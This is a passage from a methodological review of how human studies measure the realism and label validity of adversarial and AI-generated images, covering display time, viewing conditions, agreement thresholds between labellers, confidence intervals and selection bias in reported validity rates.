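Most evidence on realism comes from ordinary AI-generated pictures rather than adversarial ones. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) asked 50,444 people to tell 450 pictures made by diffusion models from 149 real photographs, and varied the display time at random. Display time significantly affected people's accuracy, as did the complexity of the scene and the kinds of flaw in the picture.

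The researchers had chosen the 450 pictures from more than 3,000, leaving out any that looked fake at first glance. Any remaining flaws took time to find, so display time probably mattered more than it would for an attack that distorts the whole picture.

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) uses display time as a measure of realism. In its timed test, MTurk workers see one face at a time and say whether it is real or generated. The software shortens the display after correct answers and lengthens it after mistakes, between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The aim is to find the display time at which a worker answers correctly about 75% of the time. Four noise patterns, called masks, follow each picture so that workers cannot keep examining an afterimage. In the untimed test, workers judge 50 real and 50 generated faces at their own pace, and the score is the share they get wrong. The researchers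 recruited 930 workers, 30 for each run.

| Generator | Faces | Time needed | Errors with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | Small celebrity portraits | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN | Small celebrity portraits | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| BEGAN | Small celebrity portraits | About 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP | Small celebrity portraits | About 100 ms | 3.8% |
| StyleGAN | Large portraits | 363 ms | 27.6% |

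Both tests ranked the generators of celebrity portraits in the same order, except that the two worst tied in the timed test because both had reached the shortest possible display time. The untimed test is the better choice for ranking because it took ten minutes per worker instead of an hour and cost about $60 per generator instead of $360.

The times do not predict the error rates. ProGAN's small faces and StyleGAN's large ones needed almost the same time, but their error rates with no time limit were 40.3% and 27.6%. In the top row, workers with unlimited time did no better than guessing, yet the timed test implies that other workers could usually tell the same kind of faces apart in under half a second. One likely reason is that workers in the timed test had more practice. They judged 450 faces instead of 100 and learned after each one whether they had been right. Zhou and colleagues mention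 no such feedback in the untimed test.

### Objects that take time to name

People can name a clear picture almost at once. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), MTurk workers identified objects after seeing them for between 25 milliseconds and two seconds. Their accuracy at 100 milliseconds was about 92% of their accuracy at two seconds.

People need much longer to recognise difficult pictures. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) tested minimal images, which are pieces of photographs so small that people can only just recognise them. When a mask followed a display of 200 milliseconds, people recognised none of them. At one second they recognised more than half, and they did significantly better with unlimited time than with two seconds. A short display therefore reduces labelling accuracy most when the attack has already made the picture hard to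 recognise.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* shows how an attack and a short display can together mislead people. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs so that neural networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. The changes were noticeable but left the animal recognisable. In a dimly lit laboratory, 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then saw ten masks, and then had a little over two seconds to choose between the two classes.

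Most people made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on clean ones. For cats and dogs, this was true of 29 out of 35 people. People also did better on control pictures, to which the researchers had added the same pattern of changes upside down, than on the attacked ones, so the mistakes were not simply a result of adding noise.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used the same data to estimate the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the attacked photographs than for the upside-down controls (95% confidence interval).

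Elsayed and colleagues say their changes do not generally alter the label that someone with unlimited time would give. Their evidence was mostly the pictures themselves, which they invited readers to inspect, and an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested 50 people on pictures of cats and dogs with no time limit. The participants mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Most answers were still correct, but unlimited time did not completely remove the effect, possibly because the changes covered parts of the animal that people needed to see.

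In three more experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, Veerabadran and colleagues showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side until the person answered. They might ask which version looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. People chose the same version as the neural networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. This happened even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a scale of 256. At that level, people in one experiment chose the version intended by the attack 52% of the time, and a neural network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time.

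This is weak evidence against labelling studies with unlimited time, because people made relatively few mistakes when they labelled a single altered picture. Asking which of two pictures looks more like a cat can reveal an influence too small to change anybody's label. The pictures were also altered with ordinary pixel attacks, so the effect sizes may not carry over to rotated, recoloured or generated images.

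### Two seconds, or as long as you like

Xiao and colleagues showed each pair of photographs for two seconds, and other attack papers that timed the pairs used a similar limit. People move their eyes roughly three times a second, so a worker gets about six glances in two seconds, or three at each photograph. That may be enough to notice a green face, but not to check whether a window frame bends slightly.

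Workers then had five minutes or more to answer. This prevents hurried clicks but does not help anyone find a flaw, because the pictures are already gone. If a paper reports "unlimited time" but not whether the pictures stayed on screen, readers can't tell whether the test was very easy or hard for the attack to pass.

*SATBench* (2022) limits answering time instead. Its MTurk workers labelled ImageNet photographs with altered colours, noise or blur, and had to respond at a beep that came between 500 and 1,500 milliseconds into the trial. A low score may mean either that workers could not see the object or that they could not find the right button in time.

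Workers who set their own pace may not look for long. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people spent an average of 7.33 seconds on each picture and judged 53.76% of them correctly. The highest scorers tended to take longer, but extra time might not have helped the others, since careful people may both look longer and know better what to look for. Fazlija and colleagues' workers took about 18 minutes to complete the entry tests and 106 pictures, or at most about ten seconds per picture.

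Dunn and colleagues set a minimum time per question. Such a minimum can't make workers look at the pictures, but it reduces careless answers and so probably lowers an attack's realism score.

A published display time can also be unreliable. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment Under Semantic Specifications*, describe a way to prove that a classifier's answer will not change as an image generator varies some feature of a picture. They wanted to claim this only for pictures that still look real, so they showed MTurk workers pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asked which was more realistic. They report that each pair disappeared after two seconds, but the worker instructions they reprint give the time as five seconds.

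If the display really lasted two seconds, workers who planned to look for five may have lost the pictures before they finished comparing them. That would push the results towards 50%, the score for guessing. With 2,000 judgments at each setting, workers were right close to 50% of the time for small variations and more than 70% of the time for the largest. The researchers used these scores to decide how far their published guarantees should extend, so a display that was too short could have led them to include X-rays that people would recognise as fake after a longer look. The workers had a good record on MTurk but were not radiologists, who might need less time to see that something was wrong.

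### Size, zoom and the original

The size of a picture affects how much a worker can see in a given time. What matters is the angle it fills at the eye. For a picture of width $w$ at distance $D$, this is

$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{w}{2D}.$$

Elsayed and colleagues fixed the picture width at 15.24 cm and the viewing distance at 61 cm, so each picture spanned 14.2 degrees of the viewer's visual field. A picture 5 cm wide on a laptop at the same distance spans only 4.7 degrees. The eye sees fine detail only in about the central 5 degrees, so a worker can take in the small picture at one glance but needs several for the large one. Enlarging a picture makes small edits easier to find if the worker has time to look around it, but with a very short display it may just leave more of the picture unexamined.

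Online studies rarely control the visual angle. *SATBench* scaled every picture to 400 by 400 pixels, but the physical size still depends on the screen and the browser's zoom, and workers can lean closer. Veerabadran and colleagues required a computer rather than a phone. Because they expected people to view the pictures in different ways, they also designed their changes to keep fooling networks when a picture was shrunk to half its width, moved, or rotated by up to 30 degrees. Zoom matters especially for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide. Enlarging one makes its blocks or blur obvious, which may hide an edit and also make an unedited frog hard to identify.

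Showing workers the original image makes edits easier to spot, but it would bias a labelling study. A worker who sees a clear photograph of a beagle beside a brown smear knows what the smear is supposed to be, so the validity rate will rise.

### What workers know in advance

Workers look for edits when they expect them. Zhou and colleagues told their workers that exactly half of the faces were fake. Otherwise, some might have learned this on MTurk forums and answered differently from those who hadn't.

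In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021), each worker first saw an untouched face and a strongly altered one, then labelled ten single faces "altered", "not altered" or "could not tell". Eleven workers judged each face, and the majority answer counted. The researchers did not report how long the faces stayed on screen.

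The workers' accuracy varied greatly between attacks. At its highest tested strength, the Bandits attack fooled the face-recognition system 99.8% of the time, and the workers' majority answers were right for 54% of faces. The Square attack fooled the system equally often at the same strength, but the workers were right for 97% of faces. Square uses its full allowance of change on every picture, whereas Bandits stops once the system gives the wrong answer.

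The preview could have raised or lowered these scores. It showed workers what kind of pattern to look for, which should help them find fainter versions of it. But the example was altered at a strength of 50, while the Bandits faces went up only to 20. A worker who has just seen a badly damaged face may decide that a slightly grainy one is fine. Showing the preview to only some workers would reveal which effect was larger. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020) used a similar design to study training. Its 496 participants judged real and generated faces at three resolutions and were randomly assigned to receive feedback on their answers or none.

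For most of these conditions, a reader who knows what the researchers did can at least tell which way the result probably leans:

| Viewing condition | Share of attack images taken as real | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short display | Higher | Usually lower |
| Small picture | Higher | Lower if the class depends on fine detail |
| Original on screen | Lower | Higher, because workers can see the intended class |
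| Warning about edits | Probably lower | Hard to predict |
| Preview of a strong edit | Could go either way | Hard to predict |

A paper should report how long each image was displayed, separately from how long workers had to answer, and whether a mask followed the image. If workers set their own pace, the median time per image is more useful than the words "no time limit". Readers also need to know the image's size on screen, whether workers could zoom in or use a phone, and the exact wording of any warning or practice examples. With these details, readers can allow for viewing time when they interpret results. A validity rate of 90% is stronger evidence for an attack after half a second than after a minute, while a realism score near 50% is more impressive after a minute.

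### Measuring the effect of time

A study could measure the bias by showing the same attack images at several display times, such as 250 milliseconds, two seconds, ten seconds and no limit, mixed with clean images at each one. Some workers would name the object, with a "none of these" option, and others would say whether the picture had been altered. Kamali and colleagues ran the closest existing study, but they asked only whether a picture was real.

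Clean images are needed for both questions. In the self-paced test described above, people called about 52% of the AI pictures fake, but they also called 44% of the real photographs fake, so they could barely tell the two apart. If longer viewing raised both figures equally, people would have become more suspicious rather than better at spotting fakes.

For labels, the comparison with clean images corrects only part of the bias. Suppose workers correctly name 90% of the clean images and 60% of the attack images at 250 milliseconds, and 98% and 88% with no time limit. The short display lowers the score by 28 points for attack images but by only eight for clean ones. A researcher who used only the short display and subtracted one score from the other would conclude that the attack lowers accuracy by 30 points, when the drop is only ten if workers have time to look. Researchers therefore have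 to show the attack images themselves at more than one display time.

Each worker should see a given picture at only one display time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed observers the same pictures twice, first for a limited time and then until they answered, which took two seconds on average. The pictures showed upright and rotated objects, including some rotated views that a classifier had got wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the first viewing could have helped with the second. Time was also not the only difference, because the untimed version showed the labels from the start and left out the noise after the picture.

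The right display time depends on the attack. A driver may have a second or two to read an altered road sign, while someone watching a pirated boxing match may have hours to recognise what is on screen. Testing several display times would let readers pick the one closest to the case they care about. Detecting a fall in the validity rate from 85% to 80% would take roughly 900 answers per display time, or 3,600 for four, and somewhat more to allow for workers who each give many answers. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues collected 2,740 answers at a single display time.

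## How many labellers must agree

The agreement threshold is the number of workers who must give an image its intended label for the image to count as valid. If three of five workers label an attacked 4 as a 4 and the other two label it a 9, the image passes a majority vote but fails any stricter threshold. Changing the threshold can change the validity rate by tens of percentage points, even when the labels stay the same.

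### One set of votes, five results

Suppose $n$ workers see an image and each gives the intended label with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least $t$ of them give it is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The table applies this to five workers and three sets of images. In the mixed set, half the images are clear ($p$ = 0.95) and half are doubtful ($p$ = 0.45).

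| Rule | What counts | Every image at 0.7 | Every image at 0.9 | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Each matching answer, with no vote | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Plurality | Images whose most common answer is the intended label | 95% | Almost 100% | 85% |
| Majority | Images with at least three matching answers | 84% | 99% | 70% |
| Four of five | Images with at least four matching answers | 53% | 92% | 55% |
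| Unanimity | Images with five matching answers | 17% | 59% | 40% |

The plurality figures hold if there are ten classes, wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine incorrect ones, and ties are broken at random. If every labeller who rejects "4" chooses "9", a plurality vote gives the same result as a majority vote.

In both the first and last sets, 70% of single answers match. When all the images are equally readable, a majority vote raises the rate to 84% and requiring unanimity lowers it to 17%. In the mixed set, a majority vote barely changes the rate, and requiring unanimity lowers it only to 40%, because most of the clear images still pass. The rate under a stricter rule therefore can't be worked out from the majority rate alone.

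The strictness of a percentage threshold also depends on the number of workers. Requiring at least 70% agreement means that seven of ten workers, four of five, or all three of three must agree. If each worker independently agrees with probability $p$ = 0.7, an image passes 65%, 53% and 34% of the time, respectively.

### Real votes under different rules

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) had three MTurk workers label each of 50,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. About 82% of individual answers matched the official label. A majority vote, with a random choice when all three workers disagreed, matched it for 91% of the photographs. All three workers gave the official label for only 60%, so the choice of agreement rule alone changed the score by 31 percentage points.

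A threshold can also leave some images without an agreed label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an early account of the digit study by Tramèr and colleagues, which tried to change the digit that people saw. The study required 70% of the people who saw a digit to agree on its label. For an attack that changed a few pixels, people agreed on a new label for 48 of 100 digits, agreed on the original for 34, and reached no agreement on 18. The share of digits that kept their label is therefore 34% if the undecided ones count as changed, or 52% if they count as unchanged.

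The same paper's results table puts the share of changed digits at 55%, not 48%. The researchers used plurality to choose digits for testing classifiers, which may explain the difference if it assigned seven of the 18 undecided digits to a new label. The later paper reports 55 changed digits under the 70% rule but still lists 34 unchanged and 18 undecided, which adds up to 107 digits instead of 100.

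*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* uses a much more lenient rule. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 each classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled a strong classifier. A picture counted as valid if any two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. 72% of the pictures were valid, although the three people averaged only about 64% accuracy. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier.

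Attack papers usually benefit from a low threshold, but here a high threshold would have made the classifier look better. Removing the 727 invalid pictures from the test raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. A stricter rule that removed half of the 2,629 pictures would have raised it to about 85%.

### What Song's votes can show

The success rates of about 84% to 91% in the study by Song and colleagues are based on majority votes among five workers. The appendix reports only that all five agreed on one label for more than 40% to 50% of the pictures, depending on the dataset, and for about 55% of the faces. That label may not have been the intended one. If all five workers read an intended 1 as a 7, the attack has failed despite their agreement.

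If the two sets of figures describe the same pictures, together they limit how many images could have passed a unanimity rule. Since 91.1% of the faces passed the majority vote, workers can have agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for at most 8.9%. Between 46% and 55% of the faces would therefore have received all five votes for the intended label. For a dataset with 40% full agreement and an 84% majority rate, the range would be 24% to 40%. A unanimity rule like the one in the bird-or-bicycle contest would reduce the attack's success rates by roughly half, and possibly by more.

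The votes also suggest that some faces were clear and others doubtful. If all the faces had been equally easy to read, a majority rate of 91.1% would mean that each worker recognised the intended gender about 76% of the time. All five workers would then have recognised it for only 26% of the faces, well below the minimum of 46%.

*Defuse* reports the share of annotators who chose each image's most common label. This share was lower for house numbers than for handwritten digits. The measure avoids a threshold, but, as in Song and colleagues' appendix, agreement on the wrong label also scores highly. Reporting how many of the five annotators chose the intended label would let readers apply their own threshold.

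### Images that only just pass

When few people vote, some images pass by luck. In the mixed set, about 93% of the images with exactly three matching answers out of five are doubtful ones, because clear images rarely get so few. New workers would recognise the images in this group 49% of the time on average, compared with 60% in the first vote. If five new workers voted on each image, 45% of the images would pass again.

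The same thing happens, less severely, to the passing images as a whole. Their original workers gave the intended label in 87% of answers, but new workers would do so in about 81%.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains this effect with coins. If someone flips each coin in a large pile of fair coins ten times, a few will land heads every time. These coins will look two-headed, but flipping them again would show that they are fair.

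Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built the ImageNet-V2 test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. At least ten MTurk workers saw each candidate photograph from Flickr and selected it if it showed the named object. The researchers then chose new photographs so that their selection rates matched those of the original ImageNet photographs. The average rates looked close, at 73% for the new photographs and 71% for the old, yet classifiers were on average almost 12 points less accurate on the new set.

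Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per photograph. The workers selected 85.2% of the original photographs and 80.7% of the new ones, so the new set went from leading by two points to trailing by 4.5. Both scores rose, probably because this team paid more and hired only workers with a good record. The order reversed because the Flickr pool held more poor photographs than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. A Flickr photograph that scored well with ten workers was therefore more likely to have done so by chance. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

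They also give a simple model of how the number of workers matters. It describes how recognisable the candidate images are with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The images to be matched follow a similar curve, shifted slightly upwards. After matching on the votes of $n$ workers, the chosen images are as recognisable as a mixture in which a share

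$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

comes from the better curve and the rest comes straight from the unfiltered pool. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, that share is 56% for five workers, 71% for ten and 91% for 40.

The original ImageNet-V2 votes show the same pattern. Engstrom and colleagues chose photographs using five votes each, then measured them with the votes they had set aside, and the average fell by two to three points. Choosing with five workers instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

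Tsipras and colleagues point out that when an official ImageNet label gets a low score in a new vote, the score is more likely to be an underestimate, because earlier workers had approved the photograph. So three votes out of five probably mean something different for a clean ImageNet photograph, whose score may be low by chance, than for an attack image that nobody had checked before.

Researchers can overstate how recognisable the selected images are if they use the same workers' answers to select and measure them. This matters most when they go on to use those images, as Song and colleagues did to test other classifiers. They can avoid this by selecting images with one group of workers and measuring them with another. The share of individual answers that match the intended class, calculated over all the images, including those that failed, does not have this bias.

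### Slips and real doubts

The case for a low threshold is that a dissenting vote may just be a mistake. If each worker independently labels a clear image correctly 98% of the time, five workers will all get it right 90% of the time, 20 workers 67% and 60 workers only 30%. If the vote must be unanimous, hiring more workers makes an attack look less successful even though the images have not changed.

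Wei and colleagues found that workers labelling CIFAR-10 confused trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs of classes, so strict agreement rules would discard a disproportionate number of vehicle images. An attack tested mostly on vehicles would therefore seem to damage its images more than an attack tested on frogs.

Some clean images cause little disagreement. Tramèr and colleagues showed their evaluators 100 unaltered MNIST digits. For 98 of them, everyone who saw the digit gave the same answer, and for the other two, more than 90% agreed. A split vote on an attacked digit is therefore fairly good evidence that the attack damaged it. On CIFAR-10, disagreement may instead come from blurry photographs and hurried workers. Wei and colleagues gave workers a reason to hurry by paying a base rate of three cents for ten pictures and a bonus for labelling more.

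The argument for a high threshold is that a low one lets through images that most people cannot read. In the mixed set, 41% of the doubtful images pass a majority vote, compared with 13% when four of five workers must agree and 2% when all five must. A high threshold also reduces the number of images that pass through lucky guesses, which a majority vote cannot prevent when there are only two classes. If all five workers guess the gender of an unreadable face, the face passes a four-of-five threshold 19% of the time and a unanimous one 3%.

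Images near the threshold can also affect measured classifier accuracy. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool, one from photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected and one from the ten most-selected photographs in each class. Compared with the original ImageNet, average classifier accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the first and 2.1 points higher on the second. They had removed mislabelled photographs from all three of their sets by hand, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the 14-point range across those sets. If attack images behave similarly, a stricter vote would make an attack look less effective against other classifiers, because it would remove the images they misclassify most often.

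With more workers, researchers can tolerate occasional slips and still exclude doubtful images. Requiring eight votes out of ten would pass 99% of the clear images in the mixed set and only 3% of the doubtful ones. Requiring all five workers to agree excludes about as many doubtful images but also loses 23% of the clear ones. For most attack studies, a rule like eight of ten is probably worth the extra cost. If researchers can afford only five workers, four of five is a reasonable compromise, provided they choose it before seeing the votes.

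*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* shows that the threshold matters much less when images are very clear. The majority vote of three workers matched the intended label for 98.7% of its more heavily altered pictures and 99.7% of its lightly altered ones, or 99.2% overall. However, the overall rate could still have been this high if each worker had been wrong about 5% of the time, and all three would then have been right for only 85% of the pictures.

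### Clean images under the same rule

A clean-image control shows how much of a low score comes from the agreement threshold itself. Suppose all three workers give the intended label for 45% of an attack's images. On CIFAR-10, where workers like those hired by Wei and colleagues all give the intended label for only 60% of unmodified photographs, the attack has lowered the score by 15 points. On MNIST, where almost every clean digit gets full agreement, it has lowered the score by more than 50 points.

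The comparison works only if researchers score both sets by the same rule and with the same number of workers. Suppose the majority vote is correct for 91% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 82% of an attack's images, a loss of nine points. If single answers on the clean photographs are also correct 82% of the time, comparing the attack's majority-vote score with that figure would hide the loss.

Even a matching control does not make the choice of rule irrelevant. If workers recognise every clean image 95% of the time and every attack image 85% of the time, five workers per image give these results:

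| Rule | Clean images | Attack images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Majority | 99.9% | 97.3% | 2.5 points |
| Four of five | 97.7% | 83.5% | 14 points |
| Unanimity | 77.4% | 44.4% | 33 points |

Depending on how many labellers must agree, an attack paper could report that its images lose less than three points and a critic could report that they lose 33, using the same answers. Studies with different numbers of workers are best compared by their single answers, because adding workers does not shift the average of those answers.

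### Confidence intervals for repeated answers

A thousand answers do not amount to a thousand independent pieces of evidence when five of them concern the same image and 50 come from the same worker. A blurred image tends to produce several wrong answers, and so does a careless worker. For the share of matching single answers, $p$, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left[1+(m-1)\rho_{\text{image}}+(k-1)\rho_{\text{worker}}\right].$$

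Here $N$ is the number of answers, $m$ is the number of workers per image and $k$ is the number of images per worker. The two $\rho$ terms are the correlations between two answers about the same image and between two answers from the same worker.

If 200 images from the mixed set each get five answers from a pool of 20 workers, and 70% of the answers match, the formula that treats every answer as independent gives a 95% interval of ±2.8 points. Because some images are clear and others doubtful, $\rho_{\text{image}}$ is about 0.3, which widens the interval to ±4.2. If workers' scores also vary with a standard deviation of about ten points, $\rho_{\text{worker}}$ is about 0.05 and the interval grows to ±6.1, more than twice the first figure. Hiring 100 workers to label ten images each would reduce it to ±4.6 with the same number of answers.

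In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, each person rated 50 attack images assigned at random, so two people might not see the same ones. Correlation between ratings from the same worker therefore matters more than correlation between ratings of the same image. At the same worker correlation, 50 ratings from one person give about as much information as 14 or 15 from different people.

Researchers should use the number of images, not the number of answers, as the sample size for a rate that comes from votes, because each image counts once. Song and colleagues' 91.1% for faces comes from only 200 pictures, so the interval around it is about ±4 points. For the 9,000 digits in the same experiment, the interval is ±0.7 points. These intervals account for several answers per image but not for workers who voted on many images, so the correct intervals are probably wider.

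One way to account for differences between workers in the confidence interval is to assign them to teams. Each team of five labels its own block of images, and nobody joins a second team. The researchers draw whole blocks at random, with replacement, recalculate the validity rate, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval, which is reliable only if there are many blocks. If workers aren't confined to teams, researchers can instead fit a statistical model that gives every image its own difficulty and every worker their own error rate, then apply the agreement threshold to votes simulated from the model.

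Requiring several labellers to agree doesn't help if the same person votes twice on an image. With five votes per image, two people can form a majority if one of them votes twice. Engstrom and colleagues found that for 5.6% of the answers in the original ImageNet-V2 data, the same worker had judged the same image more than once, and they blocked such repeats in their own study.

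## Which images are shown to people and how they are counted

The validity rate also depends on which images workers see. In attack papers, workers usually see only images that fooled the classifier. The search for these images collects pictures of the wrong class as well as real successes, so the images shown are not a random sample of what the attack produces.

### How a 5% error rate becomes 83%

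Suppose a generator draws the wrong class 5% of the time. The classifier errs on 1% of the correctly drawn pictures and disagrees with the intended label on 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 pictures, the counts are:

| | Classifier gives the intended label | Classifier gives another label |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shows the intended class | 9,405 | 95 |
| Picture shows something else | 25 | 475 |

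The attacker's software records 570 successes, but in 475 of them (83%) the generator failed to produce the intended class, so the classifier was right not to give the image that label. The true validity rate among the fooling images is 17%. If the researchers had instead shown workers a random sample of all 10,000 images, the rate would have been 95%.

Workers' mistakes then make the attack look better than it is. If they accept every valid image and one in ten invalid images, they accept 95 valid images and about 48 invalid ones. The reported validity rate is 25%, but a third of the accepted images are invalid.

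If workers accept a share $c$ of the correct pictures and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, researchers can recover the true rate $V$ from the reported rate $R$:

$$V=\frac{R-a}{c-a}.$$

Here that is $(0.25-0.1)/(1-0.1)$, or 17%. A clean-image control estimates $c$ but not $a$. To measure $a$, researchers would have to mix in pictures known to show another class, such as sloppy 7s scored as if their intended class were 1.

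A more accurate classifier makes the problem worse. If it erred on 0.1% of the correct pictures, only 2% of the fooling images would be valid. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) measured a similar effect with DeepJanus, a program that bends the strokes of a handwritten digit until a classifier misreads it. The researchers ran it on two digit classifiers and showed MTurk workers 90 fooling digits from each, with one worker per digit. Workers failed to recognise the original digit in 21 of the images that fooled the 99.11%-accurate classifier and in eight of those that fooled the 84.34%-accurate one. The program had to distort digits further to fool the more accurate classifier, so people misread more of them too.

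Edited images raise the same concern when an attack tries many versions of each one. The rotation attack by Engstrom and colleagues tries up to 775 versions of a picture and succeeds if the classifier gets any of them wrong. If one version in a thousand lost its class, independently of the others, 54% of pictures would have at least one such version among the 775. Neighbouring rotations look alike, so the real figure would be lower. But a check on a few random rotations could still miss the versions the attack selects.

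### The case for blaming the classifier

Song and colleagues base their claim that the classifier is more likely to be at fault than the generator on how much each network's output can change when its input changes slightly. For a linear function with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, they prove that if no input moves by more than $\epsilon$, the average change per output is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

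$$\epsilon K\left(m+4\sqrt{\frac{m^2\ln 2+m\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the largest size that any weight can have. The limit is low for a function with few inputs and many outputs, like a generator, and high for one with many inputs and few outputs, like a classifier. Take a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a picture of 784 pixels, and a classifier that turns those pixels into ten scores. With $\delta$ at 1%, the limit is about $112\,\epsilon K$ for the generator and $1{,}613\,\epsilon K$ for the classifier. A small step in the random numbers should therefore disturb the classifier's scores before it changes what the picture shows.

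The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Both networks behave almost linearly near the starting point.
- The weights of these linear approximations are bounded and independent of one another.
- The search moves the random numbers only slightly.
- The picture shows the intended class before the search begins.

Song and colleagues call the assumptions relatively strong and say they have not rigorously proved the result for non-linear functions. The independence assumption is doubtful for a trained generator, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. The result also compares only upper limits, and the classifier's scores may change much less than a high limit allows. A small average change also doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its class, since a few dark pixels can turn a 1 into a 7.

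The last assumption matters most for the selection problem. Song and colleagues' program restarts from new random numbers until it finds a picture that fools the classifier. If a starting picture already shows the wrong digit, the program may need hardly any searching before the classifier gives the picture the attacker's target label, however steady the generator is.

However, a powerful search can outweigh these bad starts. If it made the classifier misclassify half of the correctly drawn pictures in the worked example without changing their class, there would be 4,750 real successes and 475 false ones, a validity rate of 91%. With the example's error rates, the search would have to succeed on about a third of the correct pictures to reach the 86.6% that workers confirmed in Song and colleagues' first experiment. Their high validity rates are therefore compatible with the selection problem,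 but the rates come from an effective search as well as a good generator.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) discarded every starting picture that the classifier did not label as intended, which in the worked example would remove 475 of the 500 wrong drawings. They then varied the generator's random numbers until the classifier's label changed. With one generator of handwritten digits, this search produced 96 fooling images, but people confirmed the intended digit in only 42. Another 25 were recognisable as digits but had not kept their label. Most of these losses must have happened during the search, contrary to what Song and colleagues' argument predicts, probably because the search doubled its step size whenever it stopped making progress, so its steps were not always small.

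### An ordinary generator and a tuned one

The best direct evidence on selection comes from Dunn and colleagues, who tuned a generator to attack a particular classifier. Workers labelled fooling images that the generator had produced by accident before tuning, as well as those it produced afterwards. In the untargeted case, 66% of the accidental images kept their intended label, compared with 80% after tuning. In the targeted case, the figures were 58% and 80%.

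Tuning produced far more fooling images, and the ratio of valid to invalid ones rose from about 2:1 to 4:1, even though tuning a generator to fool a classifier can encourage distorted digits. An ordinary generator rarely fools a good classifier, so its own mistakes make up a large share of the few fooling images it produces. If the classifier erred on 1% of correct digits and caught 95% of wrong ones, the generator would need to draw the wrong digit only about once in 185 attempts to bring the validity rate down to 66%.

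Some of the improvement may have come from the ordinary training steps, which made up about nine in ten steps during the tuning and may have made the generator produce the right digit more often. Either way, the underlying generator's usual performance does not show whether an attack's fooling images are valid.

### Hand-picked images and mismatched strengths

Researchers can raise a human score considerably by choosing which images to show. In *Deep Koalarization* (2017), a study of recolouring rather than an attack, the researchers say they discarded all the poorly recoloured photographs. They showed 41 people nine that they thought could pass as real, along with three others. People took the recoloured photographs for originals 45.87% of the time. That score covers only the method's best results, so it doesn't show how the discarded photographs would have done.

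Drawing the images at random avoids this. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes dividing 3,000 attack images and 3,000 unmodified ones into 60 sets, with at least ten people rating each set. This takes at least 600 people for each combination of attack and classifier. A cheaper way to ensure that heavily altered images are included is to sort the images by how much the attack changed them, divide them into equal groups and draw the same number from each. The DeepJanus study used nine such groups for each digit.

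A paper can also overstate an attack's success by combining the validity rate from a weak setting with the fooling rate from a strong one. With Maryam and colleagues' digit generator, for example, the smaller step size produced eight fooling images from 99 usable starting pictures, and five of them kept their label (63%). The larger step size produced 96 fooling images, and 42 kept their label (44%). Multiplying the smaller step size's 63% validity rate by the larger one's 97% fooling rate would give a success rate of 61%, but the actual rates are 5% at the smaller step size and 42% at the larger.

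Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting both the attack's success rate and workers' accuracy at every strength. At strength 10, their NES attack fooled the face-recognition system 76% of the time, and the workers' majority vote on whether a face had been altered was right for 47% of faces. At strength 30, the figures were 100% and 66%. No strength both fooled the system every time and kept workers' accuracy at 47%. Fazlija and colleagues take another precaution by running each colour attack at the settings its original paper validated against a similar classifier.

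Averages can also combine settings. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports one validity rate for an equal mix of mild and coarser changes, and a separate rate for each half. An average alone could hide a strong setting that often changes the class.

### Answers and classes left out

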